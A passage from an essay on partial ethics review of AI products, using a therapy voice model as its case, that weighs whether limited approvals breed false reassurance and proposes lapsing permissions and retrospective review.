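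COGR, an association of US research universities, worked with the National Science Foundation on a letter that sets such a deadline. Universities can use it for grants under 45 CFR 46.118. One year after the date in the letter, the university must either confirm that the project still has no immediate plans to involve people or prove that an IRB has approved the project. Universities that use the letter track the deadline in their financial or IRB systems, so they don't rely on the researcher to remember it.

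A university could keep confirming for years that it has no plans, but this does no harm because nobody can take part in the meantime. If customers are already using a commercial system, however, they remain exposed until the question is settled, so the permission should lapse if the answer is late. A reviewer might allow one extension, with written reasons, but only if the delay exposes no additional people.

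### Whether a partial review is worse than none

A critic could accept all these remedies and still think it better not to issue partial reviews. A therapy service knows it has to ask questions about a voice model that nobody has reviewed, but it may stop asking once it sees a signed page with "ethics" at the top. The developer can then avoid those questions with little effort, while the review's conditions are in a table that few people will read.

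Experience with research ethics gives this objection some support. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that some researchers now treat advance approval as a "tick box" exercise. Bernstein and colleagues worry that an overly lenient panel could amount to "ethicswashing". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) also points out that researchers have little incentive to mention harms because funders tend to ask about benefits to the public.

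Contrary to the critic's assumption, only some buyers will become more careful when there is no review. Others will take the lack of a warning as a good sign, and the developer's advertising will reassure them anyway. Without a review, the problems may also go unnoticed. At Stanford, the panel found additional risks in about three quarters of the small projects, even though the researchers had just written a page about risks.

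The damage from false reassurance also depends on how large a step the reviewer allowed. OpenAI's tests of its model for long tasks were falsely reassuring, but only staff were using the model when the failures appeared. A full release after the same tests would have exposed the public to those failures. A partial review can likewise be wrong without doing much harm if it permits only a small step that the developer can reverse.

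It is still uncertain what buyers do with the document. Most research on ethics review doesn't follow projects long enough to help. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI conferences looked at single rounds of review, or at ethical practice more broadly, and didn't consider whether the reviews shaped the research. A developer could test the critic's claim by showing some therapy services the specimen and others only a technical description, then asking each what it would use the model for. If those that saw the specimen were more willing to turn on live alerts, the critic would be right about that document, and the reviewer would have to rewrite it.

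Dawson and colleagues propose adding a retrospective review after the research has taken place. For the voice model, a reviewer could return when the trial ends and check whether the developer kept to 300 clients, whether any therapist saw the results, and what the sales staff told customers about the approval.

The critic is right that a partial review sometimes adds only reassurance. This happens when the developer would do the same without it, or when the main danger is still an open question and the developer wants to release the system to everyone at once. The reviewer should then refuse permission in a single sentence that names the missing fact, because a salesperson could use a page of favourable findings about consent forms and electricity to promote the system.
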